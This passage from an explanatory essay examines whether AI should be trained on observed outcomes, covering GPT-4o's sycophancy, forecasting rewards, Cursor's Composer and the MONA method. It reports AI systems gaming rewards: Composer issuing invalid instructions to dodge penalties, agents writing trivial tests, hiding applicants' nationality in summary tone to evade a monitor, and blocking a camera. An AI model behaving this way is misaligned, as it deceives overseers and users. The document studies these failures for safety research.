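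The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it.

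*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published earlier that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Neither account explains how it would measure that satisfaction.

Real users give thumbs-up ratings, but usually before they have acted on the answer, so the ratings are foresight feedback. The episode illustrates the problem that hindsight is supposed to solve, but doesn't test whether hindsight solves it. It's also unclear how much harm the ratings alone did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

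### Forecasts scored once events resolve

Forecasting comes closer to what Silver and Sutton have in mind, since nobody needs to judge whether a forecast sounded sensible. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The model read headlines from before a certain date and gave a probability, p. Its reward was

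−(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Without the minus sign, this is the Brier score, for which lower is better. An honest probability earns the most on average. If an event has a 30% chance, answering 0.3 loses 0.21 on average, while answering 0 loses 0.30.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, so a forecaster has a low error if about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen.

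| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model scored worse than o1, a much larger model, before training and slightly better afterward. Part of the improvement came from combining forecasts and adding about 100,000 machine-generated questions, since the best model trained on the 10,000 market questions alone scored 0.199. The market still scored much better than every model.

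The same reward produced overconfident forecasts under one standard training algorithm. Without safeguards, the model trained with that algorithm put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the way the algorithm rescales rewards. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards.

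Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 0 in half its answers and 0.1 in the other half. Nine times in ten the event doesn't happen, and 0 scores better by 0.01. One time in ten it does happen, and 0.1 scores better by 0.19. On average 0.1 scores better, as it should. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes the two margins equal, so training pushes the model towards 0, which scores better nine times out of ten. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were extreme, although some answers then contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

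*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Training can still reinforce such a forecast if it turns out to be correct, because the reward scores only the final probability.

Turtel and colleagues avoided waiting by using questions that had already resolved. They presented each question once, in date order, because a second pass would have let the model learn the answers. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited for real events. Each evening their system collected 500 questions about the following day, and a model searched the web before giving its probabilities. The next evening, the system looked up the results, filled in the rewards and updated the model. Over eight days with three small open models, accuracy, Brier scores and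 calibration generally improved. But the models could look at prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to find other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues leave that question to future work.

They also describe a larger project by Jeen and colleagues, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions and reported notable improvements on a forecasting benchmark. Like Turtel and colleagues, Jeen and colleagues gathered the relevant information before training, so the model didn't learn what to look for.

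Forecasting suits outcome rewards unusually well because the results are public and usually don't depend on what the model forecast, though some predictions do influence events. By contrast, advice to a customer changes what the customer does, so old records can't show how a different answer would have turned out.

### Code that users keep

Coding assistants do change what their users end up with, and the results arrive quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained two products on users' responses. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

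0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so Tab does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

A programmer can accept a code suggestion with one keystroke, before running the code. Feedback on Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can come later. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor collected users' responses to the current version, converted them into rewards and released an updated version as often as every five hours. Compared with the previous version, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error, and an edit can also stay in the codebase because nobody noticed the bug in it.

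Jackson and colleagues disclosed two ways in which Composer had learned to earn reward without doing better work. One was to issue invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer sometimes needs to run a command or read a file, and the developers originally discarded any example in which its instruction for doing so was invalid. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

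Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't favor editing even after the ambiguity was resolved, and Composer's rate of editing began to fall sharply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it, so each attempted cheat works like a bug report. The argument has some merit, and avoiding real users doesn't avoid the problem, since Cursor also found unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks. But the developers caught the problem with clarifying questions by watching a statistic, and they could fix it within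 hours of finding it. A developer that grades television advice after a month would take longer both to find such a problem and to fix it.

### Waiting for the outcome

If each round of training has to wait for the consequences of the previous round, the delay limits how many rounds fit in a year. The first three rows of this table use the reported cycle times, and the last two are illustrative.

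| What the developer waits for | Time per round | Most rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to Tab's suggestions | 2 hours | 4,380 |
| Responses to Composer's work | 5 hours | 1,752 |
| Next-day events in FutureWorld | 1 day | 365 |
| A customer's verdict on a television | 30 days | 12 |
| The result of a year's career advice | 1 year | 1 |

Having more customers doesn't shorten this delay. If a million people live with their televisions during the same 30 days, the shop gets a million grades, but all of them apply to the assistant as it was a month earlier.

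That matters because of how the usual algorithms work. The policy gradient method that Jain and colleagues use estimates how to change a model by averaging

reward × (direction that makes the output more likely)

over outputs that the current model produced. Once training changes the model, its old outputs are no longer a fair sample of what it does. A shop could start a new batch every day and train on whichever grades had just arrived, but those grades would always describe a model 30 days out of date. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's outputs is harder and makes it more likely that training will push a behavior past the point where it helps.

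Silver and Sutton see an advantage in some of this slowness. They suggest that waiting for real results, as new drugs still require in trials, could act as a natural brake on AI systems improving themselves. A company competing to sell televisions may not want to wait, which is one attraction of simulated hindsight.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes never reach the developer. Over five days, Han and colleagues couldn't retrieve the answers to an average of 35.65% of their questions at the scheduled time, because some websites published late and organisers postponed or cancelled some events. The researchers discarded those questions, which wasted the computation used on them.

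Missing outcomes do more damage when the reason they are missing is related to how things turned out. Suppose a shop surveys customers a month after they buy a television, when 80% of them are satisfied. If half of the satisfied customers respond but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, then out of every 100 customers the shop hears from 40 satisfied people and 5 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that 89% are satisfied. Surveying more customers doesn't reduce this bias.

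This problem can grow during training, as happened with Composer's broken instructions. If missing outcomes carry no penalty, training can favor outputs that cause them. A shopping assistant that discouraged unhappy customers from answering the survey would look better than one that sold them the right set.

The shop also never observes what would have happened after a different recommendation. An outcome can be acceptable even when another recommendation would have led to a better one, as with the dishwasher customer who never learned about the cheaper machine. Developers can get around this by giving similar customers different answers at random and comparing the average outcomes, but they need enough customers to separate the effect of the answer from other influences.

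### Noise from other causes

A customer's satisfaction after a month depends on the television, but also on the delivery, the broadband connection and whether their team won. With a random comparison these influences cancel out on average, though only over many cases. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group as

n ≈ 16(s/d)²,

where d is the effect that the developer wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of outcomes between customers. The 16 comes from the usual tolerances of a 5% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, and comparing two groups doubles the variance, which gives 2(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

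The shop needs 64 customers per group if the effect is half the size of s, and 6,400 if it is a twentieth of s. To detect whether a new assistant has changed a 20% return rate by one percentage point, the shop needs 25,600 customers per group, because a yes-or-no outcome with that rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 and 16 × (0.4/0.01)² = 25,600. These figures are illustrative.

Such numbers are small for Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, but they could make late outcomes nearly useless as a training signal for an assistant that gives career advice to a few thousand people. The rule also only covers telling two versions apart. Training has to find which of very many possible changes to a model would help, and Jackson and colleagues report that their signal is noisy and needs large batches, even though users respond within an hour.

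Waiting longer usually adds noise as well as delay. If each day added the same amount of independent variation, the variance after 30 days would be 30 times the variance after one, and detecting the same effect would take 30 times as many customers. The effect can also grow, for example when a customer discovers on day 30 that a television isn't 8K. Waiting is worthwhile when the effect grows faster than the noise. Even then, each customer's outcome is partly luck, so it may not be a fair grade.

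### Credit among many outputs

The television example has one false claim and one disappointed customer, but an assistant that helps somebody with a project for a month might produce a hundred outputs before anyone can measure whether the project succeeded. If training gives all hundred the final reward, it reinforces the mistakes in a successful project and penalises the good advice in a failed one.

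Over enough projects this evens out, because good advice appears more often in successful projects. But the variation from the other outputs now counts as noise. Suppose each of the hundred outputs independently adds an amount to the result with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of 10, and by the rule above, the shop would need about 1,600 projects per group to detect a one-point improvement in one output. If it could grade that output separately, with only that output's variation as noise, it would need 16 per group. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out every cause except the outputs.

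One remedy is to have an evaluator look back over the project and decide which outputs helped, as in Ngo's semi-myopia. This brings back human judgement, though the evaluator has more information than they would have had in advance. If the evaluator wrongly thinks an unusual decision didn't help, human judgement again puts a ceiling on the AI's performance, which is what worries Silver and Sutton.

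They put more hope in value functions, a long-standing tool in reinforcement learning. A value function predicts the total reward still to come from a given situation, and the system learns it from experience. Suppose it predicts a final score of 0.8 for a project on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, after the assistant has recommended a different supplier. The fall of 0.3 counts against Tuesday's recommendation before the project ends. This reduces the delay and makes it easier to tell which output affected the result. But the reward is once again based on a prediction rather than the actual outcome, so the training depends on that prediction being right.

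### Early proxies for late outcomes

Economists face the same difficulty when they want to know a policy's effect many years later. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a method called the surrogate index. It starts with older records that contain both early signs, S, and the late outcome, Y. From these an analyst estimates

h(S) = E[Y | S],

the average late outcome for people with those early signs. In a new experiment, the analyst measures only S and uses h(S) in place of Y. Combining several early signs usually works better than relying on one.

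The television shop could use first-week returns to estimate day-30 satisfaction after a week instead of a month. Suppose its records show that 90% of customers who keep their set past day 7 are satisfied on day 30, compared with 20% of those who ask to return it. With the current assistant, 80% of customers keep their set, so the index is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. With a new assistant, 90% keep it, and the index rises to 0.83.

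The estimate needs a fair comparison between the two assistants and two other conditions. First, the relationship between the early signs, S, and the late outcome, Y, must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records. Second, the choice of assistant must affect Y only through S, so that two customers with the same S have the same expected Y whichever assistant they used. Statisticians call the second condition surrogacy.

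If the new assistant recommends more suitable televisions, both conditions may roughly hold. But suppose it recommends the same televisions as before and tells unhappy customers that the picture will improve after a few weeks. Out of every hundred customers, ten who would have asked for a return now keep a set they dislike, and 20% of those ten are satisfied on day 30, as they would have been anyway. Actual satisfaction stays at 0.76, but the index is still 0.83. The index is too high because keeping a television is now weaker evidence of satisfaction than it was in the records.

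An analyst who tests a few policies designed by others might never run into this problem, but training searches through a model's possible behaviors for whatever raises the index, and it may be easier to discourage returns than to find better televisions. A proxy that is accurate for every assistant in the records can therefore become inaccurate because a developer trained on it. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added are a plausible example. OpenAI found them often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they could also favor agreeable answers.

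The shop can protect itself by following some customers for the full 30 days and comparing their real satisfaction with the index. If the two stop matching, it can re-estimate the index or stop using it. But each comparison takes another month, and an assistant that updates every five hours would go through 144 versions before the first comparison was finished.

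## The case for keeping observed consequences out of the reward

Training on outcomes reinforces whatever led to a good outcome, including methods that the developer doesn't know about. The shop could find out that its assistant had raised the index by discouraging returns only if somebody thought to check. Some safety researchers therefore want evaluators to reward a step because they can see why it is good, and never because of how it turned out.

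Suppose an assistant earns excellent ratings with a strategy that nobody at the shop understands. It may have discovered something that human sales staff never noticed, or it may have reached a situation where ratings no longer reflect what customers want. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that people can't be relied on to tell which has happened, or even to notice that they need to check.

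Developers usually respond to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way they wouldn't want, by changing the reward once somebody notices, as Cursor did with Composer. This works only if people recognize the behavior as bad, find a fix that doesn't break the system, can replace the running system, and do all this before the behavior causes serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for current systems but may fail for much more capable ones. Penalizing a system when a monitor raises an alarm can also backfire, because the system may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the behavior.

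The main concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through an undesired combination of actions that wouldn't earn it separately. Suppose the shop's assistant also handles messages after the sale. On day 0 it enrols the customer in a loyalty scheme, and on day 30 it offers points for a high rating. Enrolment alone doesn't raise the rating, and the points are worthless to a customer who hasn't enrolled. If training uses the day-30 rating to reward the day-0 action, it reinforces the enrolment, which looks harmless by itself.

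### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their method. Such an agent estimates how highly an evaluator would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves its evaluator considers good, which may not be the moves that win.

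Christiano accepted that an agent like this can't use good moves that its evaluator doesn't appreciate, but he expected its failures to be milder. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, whereas an agent whose evaluator rates actions carelessly will probably just act carelessly, and somebody will notice. He suggested starting with simple agents and simple evaluators and improving both together, so that nobody would have to judge the distant future all at once. He also acknowledged that an evaluator might misunderstand an action and rate it highly as a result.

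### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent called BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. Its text can affect the outside world only after it has received every reward it was trying to maximise, so gaining money or power there would not increase those rewards.

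The agent also has to believe this and not, for example, that somebody outside could raise its reward by altering a memory cell. To discourage such hypotheses, the design gives every hypothesis a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is how much memory the hypothesis needs to predict events during an episode, and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra memory cells divide the weight by 1,024. Keeping track of a room should take less memory than keeping track of the room and the world outside it, so the penalty favors hypotheses in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

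Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. They assume that nobody tampers with the computer and that any harmful hypothesis accurate enough to survive needs more memory than the truth. They support the memory assumption with indirect evidence that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard.

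The proof doesn't cover what happens before the agent settles. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal arguments about that period. Also, nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

The operator grades proposals without seeing anyone try them, so the agent is rewarded for being convincing, and being right helps only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter consider this a fault that people could fix by trial and error, since an agent that fools its operator still gains nothing from power outside the room. If a proposal proves faulty, better-informed operators can return and ask for the best argument against the next one. Real consequences can therefore improve the operators' judgment without entering the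 reward for the episode that caused them.

### MONA's objective

A shop can't isolate its assistant from the world, because each reply reaches a customer immediately. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, lets the agent act in the world but restricts how training passes rewards back to earlier actions. Like all myopic training, it first drops the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would add to an action's score. This removes the agent's reason to set up a later hack, but also its reason to do anything useful whose benefits come later.

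MONA therefore adds approval, an evaluator's estimate of how useful an action will be for what follows. It trains an agent in state sᵢ to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the evaluator expects to help.

These invented numbers show how the three objectives treat the loyalty scheme. Nothing else earns reward, and γ is 1.

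| Action on day 0 | Immediate reward | Rating on day 30 | Approval on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a suitable television | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sell the same television and enrol the customer | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the enrolment, by 0.95 to 0.70. Myopic training without approval favors neither action, since both earn 0. MONA favors the plain sale, by 0.70 to 0.68. For this result, the evaluator only had to think that an extra form was a slight nuisance, and didn't need to detect a plot to buy ratings.

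A developer can add MONA to a standard training algorithm. After the agent acts, the developer splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update as if each step were a complete episode.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with control incentives. A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through the variable, to a reward the system is trying to maximise.

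Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant's action on day 0 affects that day's state, which affects the next day's, and so on up to the rating on day 30. Every reward in that period counts towards the first action, so the assistant has a control incentive over all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, and later events affect neither. A MONA agent therefore has control incentives over only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval (Theorem 3.1 in the paper).

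The assistant can therefore still gain by misleading the evaluator about the current action, but not by taking an action that only prepares to mislead them later. The result depends on how the developer constructs approval, because an evaluator who waits to see later events adds the missing arrows back. It also concerns only what training rewards, so a trained model might still pursue later outcomes for other reasons.

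MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the specified reward, which may not match what people want.

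Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode, but a longer horizon doesn't always yield more reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends up with 91. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends up with −91. Similarly, a myopic agent could take the first step of a reward hack because that step happens to look good immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack, but because it could happen, they can't prove that MONA rules hacks out.

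### Tests with code and loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each of which they built to contain a multi-step reward hack.

| Task | Agent | Steps per episode | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | 10 |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | 5 |
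| Push a box into a hole watched by a camera | Planner using a lookup table, and a small neural network | Up to 50 | 10 with the neural network |

In the two language-model tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the second step's reward back to the first.

For the coding task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave it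 room to improve. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

After about 500 training steps, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were writing tests that were correct but so trivial that incorrect programs could pass them. These agents earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs.

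It isn't obvious why MONA agents avoided trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. When the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this in a June 2025 interview, David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, thought that the grading model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions didn't call for this. He considered that realistic, because a person would also find ten near-identical tests odd. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the grader's scoring may also have led the agents to write thorough ones. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

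In the loan task, the agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it while seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow predicted the supposedly correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

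MONA agents scored close to that limit, and agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply and the MONA agents' reward barely changed. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of their summaries.

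To test whether this hack needed two coordinated steps, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the decision. Early in training, the summaries from ordinary reinforcement learning swayed the untrained copy about as well as they swayed the agent, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent did much better with its own summaries than the copy did, which suggests it had learned to write and read them in a coordinated way.

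The monitor mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The loan task is therefore good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent a hack, but not much evidence about the value of approval.

### The camera in the gridworld

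The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The researchers want it to push in one box, at which point the camera ends the episode. But an agent that blocks the camera can push in both. For example, if the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 20, the intended solution earns 0.90 and the hack earns 1.80.

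Farquhar and colleagues defined approval as the future reward that a well-behaved policy would earn from each position. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval, because a well-behaved policy pushes in only one box and would never exploit the blocked camera. The agent behaved as intended with a horizon of one step, but it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions as they lengthened the horizon.

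They also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, which narrowed the range of horizons that gave good behavior. Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval a horizon of very roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked, and that noise had done much less harm than he expected. But he called random noise a fairly benign kind of error; an evaluator who consistently favored the first step of a hack would be worse.

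In the neural-network version, MONA agents again learned the intended behavior, while ordinary agents learned to block the camera. MONA training also corrected an agent that began by cheating every time. This is evidence that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives, and not only by keeping it from discovering the hack.

Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team's coding task did, and that the follow-up he most wanted was a realistic demonstration. The experiments show that MONA can prevent hacks that researchers planted in simple tasks, but they don't measure how much it would reduce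 performance elsewhere.

### Six ways to construct approval

The word "approval" covers a range of methods, and some of them bring observed consequences back into the reward. Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Here they are with the shop's evaluator in mind:

1. **The evaluator predicts how they would finish the job themselves.** The assistant's reply earns approval if it would help the evaluator complete a good sale. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because the evaluator has to be able to carry out the whole plan.
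2. **The evaluator predicts how useful the action is, assuming the assistant carries on.** They don't see what the assistant does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised, so this permits more strategies. The main experiments used it, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **The evaluator consults a stronger predictor.** This could be a research team or a prediction market. Traders might foresee that enrolled customers will give high ratings and bid up the enrolment, without anybody telling the evaluator why.
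4. **The evaluator finishes the job in a simulator or in reality, and the result determines the approval.** The evaluator won't complete a hack that would never occur to them. But they might complete one unwittingly if the assistant's first step nudges them into it.
5. **The assistant finishes the job in a simulator, and the evaluator grades the consequences.** With a perfect simulator, the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives no reward for exploiting parts of the real world that it leaves out.
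6. **The assistant finishes the job in reality, and the evaluator calculates approval from the rewards it received.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, with no safety benefit.

Safety falls because approval depends less and less on the evaluator seeing why an action helps. With the first two methods, the enrolment earns approval only if the evaluator can see some use for it. With methods further down the list, a good result earns approval whatever caused it. In the loan task, basing approval on a frozen model's decisions was enough to bring the hacking back.

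Farquhar and colleagues accept that Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight addresses flattery, but they think foresight feedback from better-equipped evaluators will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

An evaluator who only imagines the future can still go wrong. Filan pointed out that an evaluator who doesn't foresee the high rating on day 30 has no reason to approve the enrolment, and one who foresees how the points will buy that rating will object. The danger comes from an evaluator who foresees the rating without understanding its cause. In the invented example, that evaluator's approval would be 0.95, and MONA would favor the enrolment too.

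Filan's examples included an AI that sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal. An evaluator might correctly predict that the company will make money but not how. Lindner agreed that this is the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer. He thought people would rarely be able to predict a result well without much idea of how it would come about, though a prediction market could. That seems plausible for a chatbot selling televisions, but it is less reassuring for an AI that delegates work, because the person judging a delegation often knows only the goal.

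### Flattery takes one step

MONA can't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. Flattery is the standard example. The false claim about 8K is another, because it pleases the evaluator at once and leaves no later reward for MONA to cut off. Lindner told Filan that RLHF, as usually practised, is already a kind of MONA, because developers optimise one response at a time. The failures of OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings and of the shopping chatbots trained on end-of-chat judgements didn't require a long-term plan.

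Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to catch. An agent has fewer ways to deceive an evaluator in one step than in ten, and less chance to reach a situation that the evaluator doesn't understand. In the coding task, for example, agents sometimes wrote programs that handled only the listed tests, and the penalty for long code discouraged this. MONA is meant to turn a hard problem into an easier one, which developers must then solve by other means, such as giving evaluators AI assistance.

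How much easier it gets depends on how long each step is. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day before someone judges its approach. Ideally, he said, developers would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. More capable systems can do more in an hour, so the safe step may shrink as they improve, and Farquhar and colleagues admit they don't know how short it would have to be.

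### The Move 37 objection

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game baffled expert players and at first looked like a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human evaluator wouldn't have predicted how good it was. Silver and Sutton want to remove this dependence on human foresight, which is part of MONA by design.

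Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was such a good example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and he thought about it for a long time when he returned. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to grasp the idea once they had seen it. Filan thought a strong amateur would probably have undervalued it, while a top professional of the time might have rated it highly. Some opening moves that Go programs have since discovered are harder to appreciate, but he said looking ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200, is often enough to see their value.

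He proposed an experiment in which researchers could take a Go program that plays like a good amateur, use its judgement of each position as the approval, and see how much stronger than the amateur the trained agent becomes. In theory the agent should be at least as strong, but nobody can predict from the theory how much stronger. Lindner liked the idea. He expects MONA to produce systems well beyond human level, though he doesn't claim it would match the best that training on outcomes could achieve. His reason is that judging is easier than inventing. For example, he often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

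Go is also an unusually bad case for MONA. Its rules define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins really is good, and there is little reason to give it up. When the measured outcome is a customer's rating, a strange strategy that scores well might be a discovery or a hack. Whether preventing the hacks justifies losing the discoveries depends on how often each occurs and how much damage the hacks would do. The three environments can't show whether it does, because the researchers built each one so that the highest-scoring strategy was bad.

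### The evaluator has to do the predicting

Under MONA, the evaluator has to predict how useful each step will be, instead of leaving the training algorithm to learn it from later rewards. This takes a lot of work, and Lindner told Filan that producing approval would probably use more resources than MONA saves by simplifying the training calculation. MONA may save resources in other ways, as the team found that rewarding good first steps right away helped agents explore more efficiently. Farquhar and colleagues add that evaluators can prepare approval offline, so the process can be slow and elaborate. They mention tournaments, prediction markets and entire research projects. But consulting a market improves the forecast but makes the method somewhat less safe, since the market price can reflect a good result without revealing its cause.

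MONA forbids rewards based on observed consequences of the action, but an evaluator may still use information that existed beforehand, such as the product listing that would show the claim about 8K to be false. The evaluator would have to rely on their own forecast for anything that no listing covers.

### Advice for early 2025, and later work

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of early-2025 systems to try more monitoring before adopting MONA. They judged that the possible harm was still limited and that developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it became catastrophic. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. They also expected the trade-off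 to change as systems improved, especially if models looked capable of copying themselves.

By the June 2025 interview with Filan, Lindner thought that realistic tests had become much easier, because language models were better agents and researchers were better at training them. He most wanted to study models that write out their reasoning before answering. If developers reward both reasoning that looks good and the final result, the models might learn to hide the undesired part, as the agents in the loan task did. He warned that the term "process supervision" can obscure this problem. Some researchers once used it for something very like MONA, but it now often means grading each step and still training on the sum of the grades, which keeps the incentive for multi-step hacks.

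*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the gridworld experiment and studies approval that a model has learned. It examines how far approval can depend on achieved outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning, a question the six-way list leaves open. A gridworld is convenient for this because researchers know exactly which behavior is the hack, but it can't show how much useful ability a shopping or coding agent would lose.

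## Proposals to use outcomes without rewarding influence over them

MONA keeps later events out of the reward, so it also leaves out facts that emerge only later, such as a fault that appears in a television's third week. Some researchers have tried to use those facts without rewarding the AI for changing them.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody read

Suppose the shop's AI forecasts on Monday whether a television will sell out by Friday. If customers hear nothing, or hear that a sell-out is unlikely, the chance of one is 20%. If they hear that it will probably sell out, they hurry to buy it, and the chance rises to 90%. Under the squared-error score from the forecasting experiments, a 20% forecast loses 0.16 on average and a 90% forecast loses 0.09. Training on accuracy would therefore teach the AI to cause sell-outs by making self-fulfilling predictions.

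Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove this incentive from an oracle, meaning an AI that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure. In that case nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the event and scores the answer against it. The reward is

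I × S(F, o),

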